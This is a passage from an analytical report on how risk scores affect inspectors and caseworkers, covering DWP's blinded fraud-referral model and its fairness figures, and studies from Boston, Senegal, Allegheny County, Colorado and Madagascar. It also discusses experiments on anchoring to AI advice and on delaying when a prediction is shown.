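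The file can also help her guess whether the model flagged a case. The model refers requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals. If non-UK nationals made a fifth of all requests and a fifth of referrals were control cases, a reviewer with no other information would be 80 per cent sure that a case was flagged. Her certainty would rise to about 88 per cent for a non-UK national and fall to about 76 per cent for a UK national. Nationality alone is a weak clue, though a reviewer could combine it with others. Age can be a much stronger clue. The model referred claimants aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, so a request from a 67-year-old almost certainly reached the reviewer because of the model. Requests from claimants aged 66 and over make up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

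A referral might also come from one of DWP's other fraud controls. If the same reviewers handle those cases, they have another reason to be unsure where a case came from, but a referral from one of those controls would hardly make them less suspicious.

Control cases also delay payments to honest claimants. In the example, nine in ten control cases involve honest people whom DWP picked by chance, and who may need the money for rent or food. DWP reports same-day payment for requests that no fraud control picked out, and a median delay of one day for flagged requests that reviewers approved, though some people may have waited much longer. The delay for control cases is presumably similar to that for flagged requests.

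### Checking a file and visiting a site

DWP's reviewers work from information about the claim, while the inspectors in Chicago and at Ofsted had to visit sites in person. The arithmetic of mixing is the same for both, so a restaurant inspector given a list of flagged and random addresses should have the same expectations as a benefit reviewer given flagged and random files in the same proportions.

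Control cases take much more time in some settings than in others. An extra desk review might take minutes, but an extra visit to a building site can take half a day and a long drive. A labour inspectorate that can visit only a few sites a week will find it harder to spare a fifth of its visits for control cases. Regulators that eventually inspect every site, such as Chicago's, have an advantage because they would visit the low-risk sites anyway and only need to mix them in with the high-risk ones.

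A known score can also do more lasting harm on a site visit than in a benefit review, because nobody can later recover evidence that an inspector didn't gather. A benefit reviewer can also choose whether to ask for another document, but most of her evidence stays in the file, where a colleague can reread it. Even if DWP's barrier worked perfectly, it would show only that a paper check can be blinded, not how much a visible score changes where a food regulator's inspectors look.

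### The results for 2024–25

DWP reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective as the control sample at identifying fraudulent advances, a figure it usually rounds to "around 3 times". The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* repeats the figure as DWP's finding. DWP gives no sample size or margin of error with the figure.

DWP says the control sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This probably means that it takes the same percentage of each group, say one request in a hundred, so that the sample resembles all requests. If the sample were instead half low-risk and half high-risk, its hit rate would be at least half that of flagged cases, even if reviewers declined none of the low-risk requests. The model could then be at most twice as effective, which would rule out the 2.9 figure.

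On that reading, the share of all fraudulent requests that the model catches is 2.9 times the share of all requests that it flags. If it flags 1 per cent of requests, it catches only 2.9 per cent of the fraudulent ones. That is about three times what random selection would catch, but it would make little difference overall because the rest are left to DWP's other fraud controls.

Blind review makes the 2.9 more trustworthy, for the same reason as in the street-number example. With the invented fraud rates of 30 and 10 per cent, the true ratio is 3. If reviewers could recognise the flagged cases and wrongly declined 5 per cent of honest claimants only among them, the recorded ratio would rise to 3.4. If they couldn't tell the cases apart and wrongly declined 5 per cent in both groups, it would fall to 2.3.

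The fairness assessment also reports how often the model referred requests from each group of claimants, and how often a reviewer then declined them, relative to a comparison group. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral by the model | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
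| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Claimants who reported an illness | Claimants who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for older claimants are the clearest sign of a fault in the model. If it referred 10 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and reviewers declined 3 of those and approved 7, it would refer 28 of every 1,000 from people aged 55 to 65. Reviewers would decline about 5 of those and approve 23. An older claimant would be more than three times as likely to have a request referred and then approved. DWP concedes that for these age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and has promised to retrain it.

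DWP considers a result good when both figures are above 1 or both are below it, which is a poor test. Couples pass it because the model referred them slightly less often than single claimants and reviewers also declined them less often. But if reviewers declined 30 per cent of the single claimants whom the model referred, they would have declined only about 7 per cent of the referred couples. The other 93 per cent or so would have been checked needlessly.

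Under the same test, DWP counts the result for nationality as inconsistent, because the model referred non-UK nationals much more often than UK nationals but reviewers declined the referred requests of both groups at about the same rate. A flag was therefore right about equally often for both groups, as one would expect from an accurate model if a larger share of the requests in the names of non-UK nationals were fraudulent. Even then, honest non-UK nationals would be about 2.3 times as likely as honest UK nationals to face a check.

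Reviewers approved so many of older people's high-risk requests without knowing the ratings that DWP could see the model was often wrong about this group. If reviewers had seen the ratings, they might have declined more of these requests, and the refusals would have seemed to confirm the ratings.

But the barrier hides only the score. A reviewer can presumably still learn the claimant's nationality, and may be stricter with foreigners for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose that 20 per cent of flagged requests from non-UK nationals are fraudulent, against 30 per cent of those from UK nationals. If reviewers caught every fraud but also wrongly declined 11 per cent of the honest non-UK nationals, they would decline about 29 per cent of the non-UK group, almost the same as the 30 per cent for UK nationals.

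DWP counts a referral as correct whenever a reviewer declines the advance. It does not describe a separate check of whether the claimant was committing fraud, so refusing an honest person who couldn't produce a document in time might count as a success for the model. Claimants can appeal or apply again, but DWP doesn't explain whether a successful appeal changes the figures.

### The critics and the department's reply

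Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* accuses DWP of using a biased model on about a million people a year while fighting to keep its workings secret. The civil liberties group wants DWP to stop using any model whose disparities it can't explain. The 2025 assessment covers only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered DWP's optional questions about the others. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

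DWP told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that reviewers then rejected. That is about 2,300 rejections a year, compared with the 1.4 million advances that DWP paid in 2024–25. Given the figures, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questions whether the tool achieves enough to justify the intrusion.

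DWP replies that a human always makes the decision and that the model is three times better than chance at identifying the risk of fraud. It also says that its improved controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud than the model caught directly. It attributes some of the disparities to fraudsters who lie about their circumstances, so that a false request in a 60-year-old's name may come from someone much younger. It withholds technical details because it believes fraudsters could use them.

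The point about false identities is reasonable, and it means the table doesn't show which groups commit more fraud. But the model is still more likely to stop an honest 60-year-old's request because it resembles the false ones. Human review doesn't fully answer this complaint, because a reviewer can correct a wrong referral only after the claimant has had to wait.

The barrier is a better answer to criticism about automation bias. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* noted that the department's internal assessment of February 2024 didn't mention this bias, and that DWP did not respond when asked whether it had looked into it. Reviewers can't defer to a rating they never see, but they could still defer to the referral itself if they assume the department had a good reason to send it.

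Selman also argues that people should know when an automated tool was used in a decision about them. As in Allegheny County, the barrier limits when the agency can tell them, but DWP could write to claimants after the decision.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU and some other European citizens in the UK, has examined the complaint about nationality. It met DWP officials, visited the department and saw classified information. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepts that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model, and that effective safeguards are in place. The model still refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, so its other inputs must differ between the two groups, but the public can't check which ones.

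DWP has become somewhat more open. It published the transparency record in December 2025, though with 17 fields redacted. In September 2026, the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* about an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

### What Amsterdam told its reviewers

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored applications for welfare benefits and labelled some as worth investigating. The city did not hide these labels from reviewers when it tested the model in 2023. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, the labelled applications went to an enforcement employee, who checked whether they deserved an investigation. If they did, a second employee investigated and a third made the final decision.

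The city tried to prevent automation bias with written instructions not to trust the model too much, and trained staff to use its information in their work. It also designed the model so that people could see which data had led to a label. These measures make sense only if reviewers knew about the label. The register doesn't describe an information barrier, or control cases that would have made the label less informative.

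In trials before the live pilot, experts reinvestigated applications that the model had flagged, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The article does not report whether the experts knew why they had received these files. If all the files were flagged cases, hiding the label would have made little difference, as in the first row of the table of control cases above.

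The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model during the live pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. Neither reports comparing staff who saw the label with staff who did not, so the pilot can't show whether Amsterdam's training worked better or worse than DWP's barrier.

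### Whether anyone has tested the barrier

The evidence that DWP's reviewers don't know which cases were flagged comes from DWP itself. Currie and Spring relied on the department's answers to the public. The IMA does not report testing what reviewers knew, and neither the fairness assessment nor the transparency record describes such a test. The 2.9 figure doesn't show that reviewers didn't know, because it could partly result from reviewers recognising the flagged cases.

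DWP is also testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department has again promised that staff will make every decision, but the article does not mention any promise to hide the model's output from them.

DWP could test whether reviewers can tell flagged cases from control cases by asking them, after each decision, whether they think the case was flagged. The share of correct answers would be misleading if most referrals are flagged, so DWP should compare how often reviewers say "flagged" about flagged cases and about control cases. If they say it about 85 per cent of flagged cases and 50 per cent of control cases, they can partly tell them apart.

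That test would detect leakage, but not whether seeing a score changes decisions. To test this, DWP could give two groups of reviewers copies of the same completed files and show the risk rating to only one group. The reviewers' decisions need not affect any claimant. If the group that saw the ratings declined more of the high-rated requests than the other group did, the difference would show how much the ratings had influenced them. DWP would still need to establish which of the extra refusals were correct.

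## Field studies of inspectors and caseworkers who were given scores

An agency that hides risk scores from its staff can't learn from its own records how they would have used the scores. But researchers have studied several places where staff did see a model's predictions or choices. In Boston and Senegal, staff often passed over the cases an algorithm had chosen. In Madagascar, Allegheny County and a Colorado county, risk information changed what staff did. Most of this research is about deciding whom to inspect, and much less is about what inspectors find once they arrive.

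### Recommendations that inspectors passed over

In February and March 2016, Boston tested two algorithms for choosing restaurants to inspect (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*). At the start of each two-week period, the head inspector asked every inspector to rank the restaurants in her ward. One algorithm ranked the restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), also used ratings, prices, opening hours and other data from the review site Yelp. The city merged the top restaurants from all three rankings into one list for each inspector and shuffled it.

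The list showed no scores. According to *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a later draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, the city told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked them. But each inspector had just handed in her own ranking, so she could work out that any restaurant she hadn't ranked came from the data team. Shuffling the list hid how high a restaurant's predicted risk was, but inspectors could often still tell that it had been flagged.

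The city asked inspectors to work down the list, but they visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on it. Glaeser and colleagues concentrate on the 674 restaurants that at least one method had ranked in its top 20. Inspectors visited 42 per cent of these. They visited 58 per cent of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, 27 per cent of those that only the Yelp-based algorithm had, and 29 per cent of those that only the simpler algorithm had.

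Inspectors would probably have found more violations by following the list. Boston gives each violation 1, 2 or 5 points, depending on severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors had chosen averaged 6.8 points, and those that only an algorithm had chosen averaged about 5 points more. The two algorithms did about equally well, although the sample was too small to rule out a large difference.

Among restaurants that only one method had chosen, inspectors found about 8.0 points per visit. By a rough estimate, they would have found about 8.8 if they had visited the same share of each method's choices instead of favoring their own. This estimate assumes that the restaurants they skipped were as bad as the ones they visited from the same ranking, which nobody checked.

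The inspectors' behavior may also explain part of the algorithms' advantage. Both algorithms relied on past violations, which partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were. An inspector who knew that the data team had picked a restaurant might also have searched it harder. But she had a reason to search her own top-ranked restaurants carefully too, because she was supposed to rank highest the ones most likely to have violations.

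Inspectors most often cited distance as their reason for departing from the list, but they often drove past a closer restaurant that an algorithm had chosen. They also did not clearly favour restaurants with overdue inspections or more serious violations. Glaeser and colleagues suspect that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb, such as the belief that older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants have more violations. The restaurants inspectors prioritised had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those the two algorithms chose.

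Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, the published version of the study, that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve the department's other aims, but that doing so did not improve the outcome. Disregarding recommendations may be common. In one department interviewed for the earlier draft, 39 per cent of 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations, and only four used them every week.

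A prediction may still influence an inspector once she is inside the restaurant. She may skip most flagged restaurants because they are out of her way, but search a flagged one more thoroughly when she does go. Boston's experience is better evidence about who should plan the visits than about how predictions affect the inspections themselves. If a scheduler sets the route, as in Chicago, inspectors can't skip flagged sites and don't need to know which ones they are.

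A fixed route wastes some of what inspectors know. One manager told Glaeser and colleagues that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections close to the season, when they are busy and more likely to neglect hygiene. A scheduler could ask inspectors for such knowledge before drawing up the route, without telling them the scores.

Staff can be right to pass over an algorithm's choices. In Senegal, tax inspectors selected half of a year's audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors', detected 47 per cent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. They think the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data explain these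 results. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

The estimate for evasion varies widely between versions of the study. In another version of the abstract, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89 per cent, while Brockmeyer, in a seminar abstract, describes the amounts detected in the two halves as similar. The gap in the share of audits carried out has been steadier, at 17 or 18 percentage points. Brockmeyer says observable differences between the cases do not explain this gap.

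Auditors who had helped to choose half of the programme's cases could probably recognise the rest, even if nobody told them how a case had been selected. The 47 per cent figure could therefore mean that the algorithm chose worse cases, or that auditors put less effort into cases they had not chosen. Brockmeyer's abstract describes audits of the algorithm's cases as faster and less demanding of staff, which would fit either explanation.

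An information barrier could help separate differences between the cases from differences in how auditors handle them. If auditors only worked on cases selected by colleagues or the algorithm, and nothing in the file revealed which, they would have no reason to favour one kind over the other. Any remaining difference in detected evasion would then be due to the cases. So a barrier can keep both distrust of an algorithm and too much trust in it from influencing inspectors' work.

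### Scores at the decision to investigate

Allegheny County's call screeners see a score when they decide whether to send an investigator to a family. After the tool launched, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, mainly because database queries returned zeros for parts of their history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores screeners saw with scores the researchers recalculated from corrected data. The sample covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and excludes those the county had to investigate by law.

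Screeners took notice of the tool. For families whose recalculated score made an investigation "mandatory", the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent afterwards. The overall share stayed at around 45 per cent, so screeners were choosing different families rather than more of them.

The screeners also corrected some of the tool's errors. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they referred for investigation almost 60 per cent of the cases whose recalculated score was higher, and only about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators, who do not see the score, then opened a case after more than half of the investigations in which the displayed score had been too low, but after only 15 per cent of the others. The screeners had apparently noticed signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

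Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Across most of the range, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as cases correctly given the same score. They were noticeably less likely to investigate overestimated cases only at the top of the range, where they investigated 57 per cent of the cases marked "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all cases marked "mandatory". Perhaps screeners were more afraid of leaving a child in danger than of sending an investigator unnecessarily. If inspectors feel the same way, scores that are too high will mislead them more often than scores that are too low.

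The recalculated scores may make the screeners look more perceptive than they were. Records change as a case develops, and may later list a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change and this raised the family's score, the screener would seem to have spotted a risk that was not yet on file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* treats such changes as less important than the zeros.

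The screeners were also well placed to notice wrong scores. They could look up the family history that the faulty queries had missed, and they had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. Someone who had always worked with a score might check the records less. An inspector given a wrongly low score for a restaurant has no correct record to look up and has to find the evidence herself.

Families did not get wrong scores at random, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. A trial in a large Colorado county avoided this problem by randomising access to a similar score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children reported by callers between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. They could look up each child's score for a random selection of households,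 while the software showed no score for the others.

The team looked up the score only after someone had read out the whole allegation, and could then disregard it. This partly resembles delayed disclosure, but the team did not have to record a provisional decision first. The score appears in the meeting notes for at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available.

Children in the households with available scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving injury. That figure is from the February 2026 version of the study by Grimon and Mills and replaces the 29 per cent in the first version, from February 2025. The 21 per cent reduction falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If the score made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time.

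A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets that standard. For about 11 per cent of the children assigned to the score, the teams tried to see it but the system was temporarily down. These children did no better than the control group, which suggests that seeing the score mattered, not just being reminded to take care.

How the score helped is less clear, but the teams seem to have become better at choosing among families with similar scores. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports overall, and having the score did not raise that share or lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. With the score available, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some work in piecing together a family's history,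 letting them concentrate on the new allegation. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those in which the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

Low scores may have had a more direct effect on decisions about Black children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar risk, but they investigated both groups at similar rates when they saw the score. The sample had only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

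The Colorado trial is about how families were selected, because the county did not give investigators access to the tool. Grimon and Mills rely on this barrier in one test. Investigators found an injury in about 6 per cent of the children they investigated when the team selecting families had no score, and in about 11 per cent when it had one. If investigators did not know the scores, teams with scores must have been selecting more children who were already injured.

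Grimon and Mills acknowledge that some investigators may have known the score. The teams usually wrote it in their notes, which an investigator could have read, and some investigators might have been at the meeting. Grimon and Mills heard of no investigator consulting the score before a visit. If some did, they may have looked harder for bruises on high-scoring children, which would account for part of the increase. This problem is less likely to affect the hospital results because hospital staff had no obvious reason to know the score.

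The trial therefore supports showing a score to the people who select cases, at least if they have other information and time to discuss it. It can't show whether investigators would have done better or worse with the score, because none of them were meant to have it.

### Risk information before an inspection

A trial with customs inspectors in Madagascar comes closer to the situation of a restaurant or school inspector. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* They worked with the customs service from October 2018 to February 2019. The service's risk management unit wrote detailed comments on a random selection of high-risk import declarations, mostly about whether the importer had understated the value of the goods. It tagged another random selection to tell inspectors that managers would check their work afterwards.

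The detailed comments made inspectors 3.1 percentage points more likely to report fraud and raised the tax yield by 1 percentage point. These figures are for declarations without a separate valuation report from GasyNet, a public-private partnership that assists the customs service. Inspectors also scanned more of these shipments, moved more of them into the "red channel" for closer checks and took longer to clear them. Receiving risk information before the inspection therefore changed how inspectors gathered evidence as well as what they recorded.

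The comments in this trial were not risk scores, however. Every declaration was already high-risk, so Chalendard and colleagues varied how much detail inspectors received about the risk, not whether they knew a shipment was risky.

Results improved significantly only when comments included specific figures, such as prices, or referred to the importer's previous transactions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, because the unit may have been able to write specific comments mainly where fraud was easier to prove. Still, it suggests that inspectors benefit more from a lead they can follow up than from a general warning. A regulator might therefore lose little by hiding a bare score, provided it still passes on the specific facts an inspector needs to check.

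GasyNet's valuation reports, which are more precise than the comments, appeared to have a much larger effect. They raised the chance that an inspector would report fraud by an estimated 21.7 percentage points and tax revenue by 5.2 points. Chalendard and colleagues did not randomise these reports, so they estimated the effects from differences between ports in how often declarations with the same risk score got a report.

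The monitoring tags led inspectors to scan more shipments, but not to report more fraud or collect more revenue, probably because a scanner can show what is in a container but not what the importer paid for it. By contrast, a restaurant inspector who opens more cupboards is more likely to find violations.

Chalendard and colleagues measured fraud by what the inspectors recorded, so it is unclear how many of the extra fraud reports were correct. They think most were correct, because tariff evasion is widespread in Madagascar. Among declarations with a GasyNet report, importers stated values averaging 37 per cent below the reference price. But inspectors receive between 5 and 20 per cent of the fines they issue, and a few traders complained that inspectors had used the trial to demand bribes.

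Inspectors may also have acted on the comments because managers can more easily check how they handled a written comment. This motive resembles the fear of blame that might lead a restaurant inspector to agree with a high score. But it did not outweigh every other motive. Inspectors made smaller tax adjustments in response to comments when more than $10,000 in revenue was at stake and importers could presumably afford larger bribes.

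The UK Food Standards Agency's tool could have provided a more direct test of anchoring. An officer who saw a predicted hygiene rating of 3 would have had an anchor on the same scale as her own rating, whereas an inspector cannot infer from a Chicago score of 0.4 which violation to cite. But the agency dropped the tool before live use, so there is no data from routine inspections on whether officers' ratings would have moved towards the predictions.

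EU-OSHA found that the Norwegian labour inspectorate's tool ranks companies fairly precisely, but this finding does not cover how inspectors respond to the ranking. If inspectors know a company's risk group before they visit, some of that precision may come from their searching harder at companies in higher risk groups, as in the street-number example.

### Whether staff ignore scores or follow them

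| Setting | What staff received | What they then decided | Did chance determine who received it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston restaurants | A shuffled list without scores | Which restaurants to visit | No, only the order of the list was random |
| Senegal tax audits | Cases that inspectors or an algorithm had selected | Whether to carry out each audit, and how | No, the trial compared ways of selecting cases |
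| Allegheny call screening | A score, sometimes wrong | Whether to investigate | No |
| Colorado call screening | A score | Whether to investigate | Yes, by household |
| Madagascar customs | A detailed comment on the risk | How to check a shipment and whether to report fraud | Yes, by declaration |

None of these studies randomised whether inspectors saw a risk score before visiting a site. The Madagascar study comes closest, but its inspectors received specific evidence about prices and were checking shipments at a port. The Colorado trial randomised whether a score was shown, but to a team in a meeting room.

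Whether staff ignored predictions or acted on them may have depended more on their working conditions than on their opinion of algorithms. A Boston inspector could skip a restaurant without explaining why. An Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" report, and a customs inspector who ignored a written comment about prices left a record of doing so. An inspector in a kitchen with a high risk score is probably in a similar position to the screener and the customs inspector, because she has to sign a report that her managers can compare with the score. The overrides in Boston are therefore weak evidence that she would ignore a score while inspecting.

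Inspectors can also respond very differently to scores even when the average effect is small. If a third of them spend 30 per cent longer at high-scoring sites and the rest ignore the scores, the average visit to those sites is only 10 per cent longer. A business with a high score then gets either an ordinary inspection or one that is 30 per cent longer, depending on who comes. The department in which 39 per cent of inspectors never used the recommendations may have been split in this way, although nearly all of Boston's inspectors favoured their own choices.

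Evidence that inspectors ignore scores is not a good reason to show them the scores, because hiding a score that nobody uses loses nothing. If inspectors do use the scores, whether to show them depends on how much they anchor inspectors' judgment and how much useful information they add. The Boston and Senegal studies did not measure either effect during an inspection.

A trial to measure how seeing the scores affects inspectors' findings would have to be fairly large. Suppose inspectors record a serious violation at 16 per cent of high-scoring sites when they don't know the score, and at 20 per cent when they do. A regulator would need about 1,440 inspections of high-scoring sites in each group, or roughly 2,900 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Boston's inspectors completed 361 inspections during the pilot. Chicago's did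 about 17,000 in less than three years, so a city of that size could finish the trial in about a year if it counted the top half of its restaurants as high-scoring.

Such a trial would show whether the score changed what inspectors recorded, but not whether the extra violations were real. To find out, the regulator would need to send a second inspector to a random share of the same sites soon afterwards, without revealing the score or the first inspector's findings. Staff can fix some violations, such as a dirty worktop, within an hour. Even a visit the next morning might miss these, so both inspectors would have to go on the same day to check for them.

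## Experiments on withholding or delaying a prediction

Researchers have run trials of this kind with judges, pathologists, radiologists, fingerprint examiners and people recruited online. Participants work from a fixed set of evidence, such as a case file or an X-ray, so a prediction can change how they read the evidence but has little effect on what evidence they have. The researchers often know the right answer, so they can tell whether people who followed a prediction became more accurate or only agreed with it more.

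### With and without a prediction

The trial closest to a regulator's daily work took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) gave the judge a risk assessment only when the case number ended in an even digit. The assessment scored the risks that the person would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge always had a police officer's account of the incident, and sometimes information from the lawyers.

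In the 1,891 cases they analysed, the judge required cash bail 25.2 per cent of the time without the assessment and 25.6 per cent with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that it had little overall effect. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, looked at a slightly updated version of the same data and found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. Their counts show how both results can be true:

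| What the assessment recommended | Cash bail, judge without the assessment | Cash bail, judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release on a signed promise | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

When shown the assessment, the judge was stricter where it recommended bail and more lenient where it did not, and the two changes cancelled out. A regulator that compared only its overall hit rate before and after showing scores to inspectors could miss the same pattern. The shift would also make the model look more accurate than it is if analysts used the judge's decisions as labels. Arrestees with a bail recommendation were 2.9 times as likely as the others to have bail imposed when the judge had not seen the assessment, and 4.5 times as likely when the judge had.

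Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's error rate between cases with and without an assessment. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble without it, or released someone who did cause trouble. Nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved without it, but the researchers could still estimate the difference in error rates because the case number determined which cases had an assessment. Following the recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it.

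The trial may understate the influence of the assessment. The same court handled cases with and without it, so a judge could have learned which histories led to high scores and applied that knowledge to the other cases. The printout also listed the person's age and criminal history, so those facts, rather than the scores, may explain some of the shift. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah to develop a score that estimates how much a decision would change the outcome instead of how risky the person is.

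In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a working AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest. The experts' estimates were closer to the true values, on average, when they had its help.

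However, in about 7 per cent of the aided estimates, an expert whose first estimate was right changed it to a wrong one after seeing the AI's wrong estimate. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test needs. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with similar rates of 6 to 11 per cent, and a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent.

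A pathologist's estimate after seeing the AI's was roughly 0.55 times their own earlier figure plus 0.44 times the AI's. A pathologist who first said 20 per cent and then saw the AI's 40 per cent would therefore move to about 29 per cent and cross the threshold. Pathologists gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure, and those with more experience relied on it less.

Giving an adviser's estimate half the weight is sensible if the adviser is about as good as you are and makes different mistakes, so a weight of 0.44 does not by itself demonstrate anchoring, in the sense of undue influence. The experiment also had no group that repeated the task without the AI. Experts' second estimates would have differed somewhat from their first ones anyway, and some would have moved towards the AI's figure because both were approximating the same true value. The 0.44 and the 7 per cent are probably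 both too high as measures of the AI's influence.

Advice can also lead people to give an answer when they should suspend judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared answers with and without AI advice in an experiment with about 850 participants. When nothing was at stake, wrong advice lowered the share of answers in which people suspended judgement by 30 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 17 points. Adding stakes reduced the loss of accuracy to 11 points but did not make people more willing to suspend judgement. An inspector often has good reason to record that she could not tell whether a fridge was faulty, and a high score might discourage her from doing so.

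### Deciding before seeing the prediction

Delayed disclosure is meant to give people the information in a prediction without letting it affect their first judgement. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this with 1,156 people who estimated the probability that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 who estimated the probability that a borrower would default on a loan. All were online workers without special training, and each assessed 40 short profiles.

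Green and Chen compared six designs, including one in which people saw no prediction, one in which they saw the algorithm's prediction beside the profile, and "Update", in which they made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's, and predicted again. Green and Chen measured accuracy as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if not. Someone who predicted a 70 per cent chance that a defendant would miss court would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant did.

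"Update" produced the most accurate predictions in both settings, but the gain was small. In the defendant task, participants scored 0.768 on average across all designs and the algorithm scored 0.803, which left little room for improvement. Someone who ignored the profiles and answered "30 per cent" every time would have scored about 0.78, since 32 per cent of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested again. The average participant did worse than that, so it is hard to know whether a trained inspector would benefit as these participants did.

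People in the "Update" group also answered every question twice, and the extra attention may have helped them more than the absence of an anchor did. Deciding first also did not solve the other problems that Green and Chen examined. In every design, people could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, did not rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate, and responded to it differently for Black and white defendants.

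*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but on a quarter of the questions it had failed to recognise the right ingredient. In the "forcing" designs, people had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or press a button before they saw the suggestion.

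| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people also rejected some good advice. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the figures in the table imply that people answered about 72 per cent of those questions correctly when they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67 per cent with a forcing design.

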